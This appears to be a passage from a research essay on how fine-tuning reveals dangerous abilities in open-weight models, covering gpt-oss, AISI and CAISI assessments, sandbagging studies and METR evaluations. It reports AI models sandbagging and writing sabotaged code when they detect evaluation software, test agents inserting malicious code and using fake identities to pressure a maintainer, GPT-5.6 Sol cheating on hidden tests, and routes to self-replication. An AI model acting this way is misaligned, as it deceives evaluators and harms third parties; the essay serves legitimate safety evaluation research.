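Malicious fine-tuning clearly improved the model's performance in biology. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' baseline. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. They also added training data for finding errors in laboratory procedures, but the model still performed worse than the experts at that task.

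Neither change helped with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the agent didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing found something useful only 4% of the time.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to weak general agency, even though the model had already been trained extensively as an agent. This could mean that OpenAI had already drawn out most of the general agency the model was capable of, so an attacker would gain little by training it for any long task, including AI research. Alternatively, the experiment may have trained the wrong skill. If the agent failed because it managed its time badly, more hacking puzzles were unlikely to help much, and an attacker who trained it on a wide range of long tasks might have improved its hacking along with its other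 skills.

The imitation experiment somewhat supports the first interpretation. The precursor of o3 was presumably better at managing its time and tools, and its successful attempts should have shown gpt-oss how to do this, yet copying them hardly helped. However, the examples all came from hacking challenges, few of which may have required careful planning.

Results from other models favour the second interpretation. Cursor, like Liu and colleagues, got large gains from models that could already work as agents. Liu and colleagues trained on 7,500 tasks, about 28 times as many as in OpenAI's hacking set. Broader training would probably improve gpt-oss too.

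To distinguish the two, OpenAI or anyone else could train gpt-oss on long tasks that have strict time limits and involve no hacking, then test it on the professional hacking challenges. If its score rose more than it did after the hacking training, the original experiment trained the wrong skill. Wallace and colleagues didn't report such a test.

### From hacking to AI research and replication

OpenAI didn't fine-tune gpt-oss for AI research because it judged the model too far from "High" capability for fine-tuning to matter. Wallace and colleagues thought the released model probably already had a "small elicitation gap" in this area, because its original training included many software engineering problems and research challenges. This is reasonable, but the hacking experiment doesn't confirm it.

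Many AI research tasks reward the agent according to a number, such as how quickly a small language model trains, whereas a hacking agent either finds the hidden text or doesn't. One unsuccessful research attempt can therefore score better than another, and the agent can learn from the difference, which would make training more productive than it was for hacking. But a research attempt can take hours of computing, so the same budget buys fewer of them.

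Legitimate companies, rather than attackers, will probably be the ones who make open models better at AI research. They openly train such models to write code and run experiments, because customers pay for it. Wallace and colleagues recognised that harmless fine-tuning could produce dangerous skills as a by-product, but their simulated attacker worked alone. METR pointed out in its review that OpenAI's threat model excluded cases such as a biology start-up that did major retraining and then released the new weights. An attacker could download the start-up's model and build on it without paying for that retraining. A worst-case estimate for AI research should therefore include the best improvements that legitimate companies are likely to publish.

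Open weights remove one obstacle to replication. A closed model has to steal its own weights before it can copy itself, but anyone, including an agent, can download gpt-oss. Gpt-oss also needs little hardware, since even the larger version fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

An attacker could help with the remaining steps by opening an account with a cloud provider, passing the identity check and putting in some money, then leave the agent to keep itself running. An evaluator who tests replication without human help might rate such a model as safe because it failed the identity check, even though the attacker would pass that check for it. Evaluators of open models should therefore also test the later steps with the earlier ones already completed.

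OpenAI's cyber ranges covered some of the skills an agent would need to spread by breaking into other people's computers. One range required the agent to gain higher privileges on a small network, and another required it to establish remote control of an isolated machine. Since gpt-oss failed every range when working alone, it probably couldn't have spread that way in August 2025, with or without the fine-tuning. The ranges provide much less evidence about whether an agent could spread by renting computers.

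### Absolute and marginal risk

OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what people could already do. Absolute risk is the danger from a model considered by itself. Marginal risk is the additional danger from releasing it when other models are already available. If an attacker has a budget B, the absolute question is whether

s + gap(B) ≥ T,

and the marginal question is how far s + gap(B) exceeds the best score that the same attacker could reach with an existing model.

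OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases. In biology, it compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most tests, at least one of them scored about as well as the released gpt-oss, and OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights would not significantly advance what open models could do. In hacking, it compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model, so the study does not estimate how much gpt-oss added to the agentic abilities of open models.

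Wallace and colleagues admitted that the biology comparison underestimated the worst case for rival models, because they fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the others. The table illustrates this effect with invented scores and a threshold of 60.

| Comparison | New model | Best existing open model | Apparent addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as released | 50 | 52 | None |
| New model fine-tuned, existing model as released | 66 | 52 | 14 |
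| Both fine-tuned | 66 | 58 | 8 |

OpenAI made the comparison in the second row. It exaggerates the new model's contribution, which makes OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk more cautious, but it leaves the absolute risk from rival models unknown. The study can't rule out that, in August 2025, somebody with a seven-figure budget could have got more out of Kimi K2 than out of gpt-oss.

The comparison in the first row takes less work but is more misleading. A developer that compares its new model with a rival's, both untuned, could conclude that the new model is harmless because it scores slightly lower, even though with fine-tuning it would overtake the rival's and cross the threshold. This can happen whenever the new model has more room to improve, for instance because its developer did less agentic training.

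Even a fair estimate of marginal risk can be a poor basis for policy if every developer relies on it. Suppose the best open model scores 40 against a threshold of 60, and each developer agrees to publish only models that score less than five points above the best one available. Five releases that each add four points will reach the threshold without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning about a series of releases, and recommended considering absolute risk as well.

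### How far open models trail in 2026

The danger from an attacker with open weights depends mostly on how good the starting model is. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking. It found that the best recent open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

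The strongest open model in that comparison was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the result weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer tests of this kind. However, the longer test is closer to an autonomy evaluation, and GLM-5.2 was further behind on it.

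AISI could not tell whether the agents stalled on a step because they weren't good enough at hacking or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. OpenAI's experiment had the same ambiguity. To resolve it, evaluators would need to train the agents or help them past the difficult step.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a longer overall lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open model.

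The lag varies by skill. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points (75.3% to 81.0%). On a private benchmark, which involves rewriting command-line programs in another language, the gap was about 36 points (41.7% to 78.0%). The private tasks are less likely to have been in the models' training data. Neither benchmark tests AI research directly, but the second result suggests that public programming scores may make open models look closer to the leading closed ones than they are.

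Fine-tuning would shorten the lag. If leading closed models improve by r points a month and an open model is L months behind, training that adds g points leaves it

L − g/r

months behind. Suppose r is 3 and L is 6, so that the open model is 18 points behind. An attacker whose training adds 9 points would reduce the lag to three months. AISI thought its own tests probably underestimated open models slightly, because it didn't try to optimise the setup for them. Its estimate of four to seven months is therefore for an attacker who uses the model much as it comes.

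A newer model soon did better. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, a few days before its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the agent for setting off alarms.

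An attacker could repeat the attempt until it worked. If Kimi K3's true success rate on this test is 10% and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. That rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single success. An attacker on a real network would also risk discovery with each attempt.

That one success also matters for training, because reinforcement learning needs successes to reward. Without hints, gpt-oss had none on OpenAI's ranges. At a 10% success rate, a batch of eight attempts has a 57% chance of including at least one success. An attacker might therefore gain much more by training Kimi K3 on this kind of task than OpenAI could have gained with gpt-oss a year earlier. The finding that fine-tuning hardly improved hacking in 2025 is thus weak evidence about how much it would improve the open models of 2026.

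Kimi K3 still did much worse than leading closed models on the hardest work. On 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into an attack, it never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the target. The most capable models did so on about 20.

### What developers and governments tested

CAISI did not fine-tune GLM-5.2 before testing it, although it could have, because it had downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It turned off the external filters on the closed US models it used for comparison, but every model it tested still had its refusal training. CAISI acknowledged that people can remove refusals from open models, and described its safeguard results as a lower bound because they measured only what prompting could achieve.

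For hacking, leaving the refusals in place probably made little difference. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. The evaluation was missing a different step, training the model to add skill. Even a small change in the setup affected the scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends for formatting answers.

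The joint assessment of Kimi K3 mentions no fine-tuning either. It took place before Moonshot published the weights, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. The institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks. According to TechInformed, Moonshot has since released the weights and a technical report.

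Among developers, Meta has described its assessments in the most detail. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model designed to run as an agent on consumer hardware. The model card, reproduced on Unsloth's *Muse-Glimmer-30B* page, reports that the released model scored below Kimi K3 on all six biology and chemistry tests, and Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to enable new threats. Meta also ran tests on the obstacles that a real attacker would face, and rated the risk as moderate or lower.

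For hacking and for loss of control, the category closest to autonomous replication, Meta inferred the same rating because Muse Glimmer was generally weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, a closed model it had already rated. This inference would be sound if the same people could retrain both models, but anyone can retrain Muse Glimmer, while only Meta could freely retrain Muse Spark 1.0. Liu and colleagues found that a weaker model with training can outperform a stronger one without it. The card doesn't mention any version that Meta fine-tuned to estimate the worst case.

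Meta said it left this out for an earlier open model, Code World Model, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That may be true of most malicious users, but they don't need to be experts if somebody else retrains the model and publishes the result.

In October 2026, Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open models, and that Meta said it had passed release criteria based on the company's scaling framework. This training might make the model safer for ordinary users, but OpenAI's first stage suggests that it would do little against someone who can retrain the model, unless Meta has found a way to make the refusals much harder to remove.

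According to CAISI, Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking or safeguards. There are no known published tests with malicious fine-tuning for the 2026 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or Xiaomi. Some of these companies may have run such tests privately, but the best public evidence about what a well-funded attacker could achieve still comes from a model released in August 2025.

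Repeating OpenAI's experiment on a current model would cost more. Computing costs are roughly proportional to the number of parameters a model uses for each token, which is 5.1 billion for gpt-oss-120b and 42 billion for Muse Spark Open. If the number of tokens stayed the same, training that cost $1 million for gpt-oss-120b might therefore cost around $8 million for Muse Spark Open. Many independent evaluators and many attackers could not afford the full experiment. The developers of the largest open models can afford it more easily, and only they can run it before the weights are public.

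## Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability, teaches one or creates a danger

If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 40 to 55, the evaluator still has to work out why. The model may already have had the ability without showing it, or it may have learned something new. It may also have picked up habits that earn points on those tasks but don't help with anything else.

The training method alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model's existing behaviours more likely from training that widens the range of behaviours it can reach, and argues that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either. Good demonstrations can teach a model behaviours it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that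 keeps a model close to its original version may only amplify what it could already do.

Scores alone don't show whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can score the same before training, and that both can score higher with more training data.

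### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can study the problem by training models to hide an ability, so that they know in advance how much there is to find. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned a strong model to do its best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then trained the locked model further, without the password, and compared its new score with the locked model's score when given the password.

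For programming, the researchers locked a Deepseek model with 7 billion parameters so that it imitated Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion. They also tested mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and critiques of faulty code, and used separate problems for locking, unlocking and the final test.

Recovering the hidden performance took very little data. On tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

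The training also carried over to other tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, and performance in the other areas recovered just as well. When they locked a model on both programming and mathematics, training on one generally unlocked the other, even when each had its own password. Transfer between multiple-choice subjects was less consistent.

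Training on a kind of task that had not been locked did little to unlock the locked ones. This failure matters for evaluators, and it supports Redwood Research's point that the model must also be holding back on the training tasks for fine-tuning to work.

Training on poor demonstrations also left much of the ability hidden. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often scored far below what they achieved when given the password. Greenblatt and colleagues thought this weakened the conclusions of evaluations such as the one Anthropic ran on Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

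Reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance on programming and critiques, but only if the locked model's initial answers were good enough. In mathematics, the model imitating Pythia-1B almost never found a correct solution, so there was little to reward.

These locks may have been unusually easy to break. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, unlocking small models that had been trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned it in later fine-tuning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that success against an easily unlocked model is evidence of a weak lock, and provides little evidence about whether the method would work on more capable models.

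In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models without changing any weights. Their method moves one component of the model's internal activity close to the value it has when the model answers honestly, and two to five pairs of examples were enough to find that component. Because the method involves no training on the tasks, this is strong evidence that the ability was already there. But a model that hid an ability for its own reasons might not do so through a single component that is this easy to find.

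### Training against sandbagging

The UK's AI Security Institute, with researchers at FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested training in a more adversarial setting. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a red team built five models and a blue team had to work out which were underperforming. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, did worse unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not underperform, though the red team had given some of them odd behaviors to attract suspicion.

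Before it could train the models, the blue team classified one of the five correctly. Once it could train them, it got two right, which was still worse than chance. Training was much better at removing the sandbagging than at detecting it. A single correct demonstration of the tested task fully restored the performance of both Cedar and Oak. The researchers only found this out for Oak afterwards, because the blue team ran out of time to try it on the hacking challenges where Oak was underperforming.

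Training on a different task worked for Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks, but not for Oak, which underperformed only on the hacking challenges. General training in tool use, which is METR's minimum, could therefore fail to reveal the replication ability of a model that underperforms only on replication.

Anti-refusal training didn't help with either model. It brought refusals close to zero, but scores mostly fell, which shows that a model can stop refusing and still sandbag. This doesn't contradict Redwood Research's view that prompting a model without refusals was enough at the time, because the red team had trained its models to sandbag.

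Reinforcement learning is easier for a sandbagging model to resist, because the model must sometimes succeed for there to be anything to reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to exploit this. They taught Qwen3-14B to write subtly broken code whenever a program imported Inspect, the AI Security Institute's testing software. The model passed about 65% of the test cases without the import and about 20% with it. Reinforcement learning did not close this gap in the most thoroughly trained version.

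Supervised fine-tuning did recover it in about 100 training steps, using filtered solutions from a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model. The smaller model could hardly have taught the larger one to program, so its examples probably only broke the habit.

Jang and colleagues had to train their models to resist. Some leading models without such training reasoned about holding back when they had enough information about their situation. Jang and colleagues concluded that these models were more able to work out such a strategy than inclined to act on it.

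Combining imitation training with reinforcement learning seems to work best when nobody can demonstrate or check the task well. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd and colleagues used weaker models to supervise a stronger one that was sandbagging on mathematics, science and programming. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the stronger model to fool its supervisor. When they first trained it to imitate the supervisor's answers, it began to make honest attempts, which reinforcement learning could improve. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports that the combination recovered 88% to 99% of full performance even with a very weak supervisor. The combination failed if the model could tell training from real use, because the model could then perform well in training and sandbag afterwards.

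When fine-tuning restores a model's score, that doesn't show that the model has lost its tendency to sandbag. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, the instruction to sandbag was in the system prompt, and fine-tuning restored performance by making the models worse at following system prompts in general. This may not matter to an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do, but a developer shouldn't conclude that the model has become honest.

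All of these experiments used tasks with clear answers, and most used short tasks. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that training on correct demonstrations may be infeasible for open-ended tasks, where perfect performance is hard to demonstrate. Choosing a research project and keeping an agent solvent for a month are both open-ended tasks.

### Telling the cases apart

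Plotting the gain against the amount of training data can help show whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught one. If a model reaches its final score after a few varied demonstrations, it probably had the ability already, because a few examples can't contain much knowledge. A steady climb over thousands of examples suggests that the model is learning something.

*Excess Description Length* turns this into a measurement. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer to example i just before training on it, and qᵢ the probability that the finished model gives to the same answer. The information the model has absorbed from the data, in bits, is

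EDL = Σ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ).

Two hypothetical models that train on 100 examples can have identical scores before and after training but absorb different amounts of information. Both start by giving the correct answer a probability of 1/8 and end by giving it 1/2, so each example used before a model improves adds 2 bits to the information that model absorbs. A model that improves suddenly after two examples absorbs 4 bits, while one that improves suddenly after 50 absorbs 100 bits.

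This works less well for reinforcement learning on long tasks, where even revealing an existing ability could take thousands of attempts. So the programming agents that Liu and colleagues trained on 7,500 tasks didn't necessarily learn new skills.

Evaluators can also test the trained model on a held-out task family, a kind of task that was absent from training. Holding out individual tasks isn't enough if they closely resemble the training tasks. In the auditing game, the models played tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always made the same moves. After training on one winning game, most of them won nearly every time because they only had to repeat its moves.

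A third check is to give the same training to a comparison model known to lack the skill. If its score rises as much, the training is probably teaching the skill or how to score well on the test. The invented figures below show how the checks can be used together for a model whose score rises from 40 to 55.

| What the training did | Score after 4 examples | Score after 1,000 examples | Gain on an unseen task family | Gain of the comparison model |
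|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed an ability | 54 | 55 | 14 | 2 |
| Taught a skill | 42 | 55 | 10 | 13 |
| Taught the test | 48 | 55 | 1 | 14 |

Real results are harder to interpret. Taylor and colleagues gave the blue team a weaker model that was known to be honest, and a single demonstration still raised its score by 10 points on one set of reasoning tasks. One of the honest models in the game also gained 10 points, on difficult science questions, and the blue team still believed it was sandbagging. Oak held back on only one kind of task, so it would fail the held-out check even though its ability was real.

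Oak also shows that the size of a gain can be misleading. Its score on the hacking challenges rose by about 36 points after training on one demonstration, but by only 13 when the researchers gave it the password. Treating the whole gain as hidden ability would overstate the sandbagging almost threefold. The other 23 or so points might come from ordinary elicitation, such as better use of the tools. Some might also be luck, because the researchers trained the model for many rounds and kept the version that scored highest on the evaluation itself.

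### How training on similar tasks inflates METR's time horizon

An evaluation can overestimate a model's general ability even if nobody trains on the test questions. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, makes this argument about METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length. METR had published descriptions of its tasks, and most of these 14 were hacking contests or machine-learning engineering. A developer could raise its model's horizon by buying or generating similar tasks and training on them. It might do this unintentionally, since it has commercial reasons to train for such work.

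METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. In a simplified version,

ln(P / (1 − P)) = 0.7 × log₂(h / t),

where P is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the horizon. If all 14 tasks took two hours and the model solved seven of them, its horizon would be two hours. If training on similar tasks let it solve nine, P would be 64% and the horizon about 3.6 hours. METR's real estimate would move less, because it also uses the results from shorter and longer tasks.

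The post gives a real case in which a few tasks had a large effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take a person one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks that take two to four hours. Those six were mostly hacking contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on hacking for safety reasons.

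In the comments, a METR employee disputed the post's claim that the choice of curve produces the steady upward trend, showing that a different curve gives a similar trend. But a co-author of METR's original paper agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people misread the time horizon.

A model that trains on hacking contests may really get better at hacking. Evaluators would overestimate its autonomy if they took its longer time horizon as a sign that it could also run a business or keep itself running for hours on rented computers. The error would be smaller for an AI research evaluation, because machine-learning engineering is a large part of what it measures.

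The same thing can happen when an evaluator fine-tunes a model. METR separates development tasks from test tasks, which prevents the model from memorising answers. But if both sets consist of hacking contests, the score will still overstate how well the model does on other kinds of task.

### When the origin of the ability matters less

An attacker who can retrain the model gets the same dangerous agent whether the training revealed the ability or taught it. So the gap(B) a developer has to allow for before publishing the weights includes both kinds of gain. Gains from learning the test still don't count, because they wouldn't help the attacker.

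The distinction does affect how many people could be that attacker. *Excess Description Length* notes that bringing out a latent ability can take very little data and computation, so people with limited resources may be able to do it. If a single demonstration is enough, almost anyone with access to the weights can do it, whereas most people can't afford to teach a model a skill that takes millions of dollars.

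Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches one matters most when the concern is what the model might do on its own, because a model on its developer's servers can use a skill it has been hiding but not one it hasn't been taught. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. They note that this definition covers what a misaligned model or an ordinary customer could exploit, but leaves out abilities that only people who can fine-tune the model could reach.

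### What harmless agent training does to refusals

Fine-tuning can also make a model more dangerous to use. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained five models on harmless examples of agents browsing the web or writing code. They tested each model on harmless tasks and on harmful ones, such as spreading misinformation or deleting important system files. The table gives the percentages before and after training.

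| Model | Training | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | Web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | Code | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
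| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Hahm and colleagues report that Gemini's success rate rose by 33 percentage points, its attack success rate rose by 28 points and its refusal rate fell by 17 points. In relative terms, Gemini completed about 65% more harmless tasks and 55% more harmful ones, and refused 84% fewer.

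After training, a model may complete more harmful tasks because it is more willing to do them, because it is better at completing tasks in general, or both. On the web tasks, Qwen refused more often after training and still completed four times as many harmful tasks, so most of that increase must have come from skill. Gemini seems to have changed in both ways, since it refused less often and its success rate on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse rose from about 63% to 80%.

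Llama's result on code is the clearest sign that fine-tuning reduced caution without adding skill. After training, Llama completed many more harmful tasks but no more harmless ones. However, this result is uncertain because the trained Llama agent scores 84.3% on the same harmless tasks elsewhere in the paper.

Measurements like these also depend on how the answers are judged. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned small models on ordinary question-answering and found that conclusions about safety changed with the benchmark and the judge. After training on multiple-choice questions, one model answered safety questions with single letters, and an automated judge marked many of those answers as unsafe. Hahm and colleagues' attack success rate is probably less prone to this error, because an agent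 has to carry out the harmful task.

Some of the refusals lost in fine-tuning are easy to restore. When Hahm and colleagues made the trained Llama agent begin every response with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success rate on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then used an automated search to find better opening phrases, which restored many refusals with little loss of performance. This helps a developer that controls how people use the model, but someone who stole the model could leave the phrase out.

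When harmless agent training makes a model refuse less, it partly achieves what evaluators want from anti-refusal training. But it also makes test scores harder to interpret. If the model scores higher on a hacking test after this training, some of the gain may come from refusing less rather than from greater skill.

### Making and keeping a stronger agent

An evaluator who trains a model for a dangerous task creates weights that are worth stealing, because a thief would get the result of the training without paying for it or needing anyone who knows how to do it. The developer's own staff might also use the tuned model for something else because it is the best agent available. The evaluator can delete the weights after the test, but then nobody can rerun the test to check the result.

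The training data may be almost as sensitive as the weights. Trajectories of an agent successfully renting servers and passing identity checks could be used to train any other model, including open ones. If a single demonstration can bring out a hidden ability, even a small leak could matter. An evaluator therefore has to guard the trajectories as carefully as the weights, and should be reluctant to reuse them in training a commercial model.

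Publishing the methods lets other researchers find mistakes, but it also shows attackers what to do. When OpenAI reported its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, it described the methods only at a high level and withheld the tuned weights. That was a reasonable compromise, but it left outsiders unable to check whether a better method would have produced a more dangerous model. Jang and colleagues released their weights and code, which carries less risk because they had trained their models to perform worse.

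The agent could also cause harm during the test. In late July 2026, agents that the AI Security Institute was evaluating tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that they also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, the agents had internet access and the institute had turned off the filters against hacking misuse. The institute reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 actions outside the agents' instructions. An agent with further training in hacking or replication would be more likely to succeed at such an attempt. Evaluators should therefore cut it off from real systems before the training starts, because the agent also acts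 during reinforcement learning.

Much of this danger already exists because developers train their models as agents for commercial use. Jang and colleagues note that leading companies also use reinforcement learning to bring out dangerous capabilities before a release. A developer that gives its model additional general agent training for an evaluation ends up with a model close to the one it sells, which it has to secure anyway. The danger is therefore a weak reason for such a developer to skip this kind of fine-tuning.

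The danger of fine-tuning is a better reason for caution when a model is trained specifically to replicate itself or break into networks, which few customers would pay for. Evaluators can reduce the danger by training on harmless stand-ins, such as moving a dummy file between their own servers instead of a model's real weights, though the score is then weaker evidence about the real task. The danger also depends on how well the training works. The training has added little if the score barely rises, but if the model passes a threshold, the evaluator has learned something important and now has a dangerous agent to guard.

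## What independent evaluators and government institutes do, and what limits them

An outside evaluator can retrain an open-weight model without asking anyone, but needs the developer's cooperation to retrain a closed one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators can often only send a model text and read its output, and that they get days rather than weeks of access. METR and the UK's AISI have both written in favour of fine-tuning, but METR's recent reports on closed models don't describe any, and AISI's public documents don't make clear how often it fine-tunes the models it tests.

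### METR's evaluations from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

The work listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* begins in March 2023 with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources and replicate itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), ARC had early access to several versions of the model but could not fine-tune them. In preliminary experiments, ARC found those versions ineffective at replication. OpenAI warned that fine-tuning for the task might change this result, and that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning.

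ARC's evaluators relied on scaffolds in this period. For a December 2023 report on replication tasks, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four simple agents by combining language models with tools. They thought that once a system could replicate and adapt to new obstacles, limiting its capabilities might become much harder.

METR's 2024 guidelines made basic fine-tuning part of the procedure, but by 2025 METR was relying more on information from the developer. In its evaluation of GPT-5, described in *Progress Report* (2025), METR used an AI model to read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

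METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows in more detail what elicitation now involves, though it describes no fine-tuning. METR gave the agent up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget it had used, and found little benefit beyond 5 million. The agent seemed to do much worse with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with METR's, with an estimated time horizon of less than an hour compared with 2 hours 42 minutes. METR also read many of the failed runs and found seven faulty tasks. Removing them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

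OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, and that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. The 2024 guidelines called for the evaluator to declare that it knew of no easy way to improve performance much further, but in this case OpenAI supplied most of that declaration. OpenAI is better placed to know, since it has trained many agents, but it also has an interest in the answer, and its assurance doesn't cover techniques that nobody at the company has tried.

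METR then added a large safety margin. It extrapolated the growth in time horizons aggressively over the next six months and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. It thought that even a 20-hour horizon would fall short of what a model would need to replicate itself against opposition or speed up AI research tenfold. By the rough conversion used earlier, one successful course of fine-tuning lengthened the horizon of Liu and colleagues' programming agents 1.7 times, so METR's margin could cover three such gains in a row.

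METR, however, meant the margin to cover what OpenAI itself would develop in six months, assuming no exceptional breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing. An outsider who fine-tunes the current model for programming would probably not get further than OpenAI's next model, but one who trains it specifically to rent servers and avoid fraud checks might, because METR's tasks mostly measure software work.

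When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual refusals. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw reasoning and supplied a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold. METR did not list fine-tuning access in what OpenAI provided, and it did not describe any fine-tuning.

This time METR could not get a reliable measurement. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

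| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

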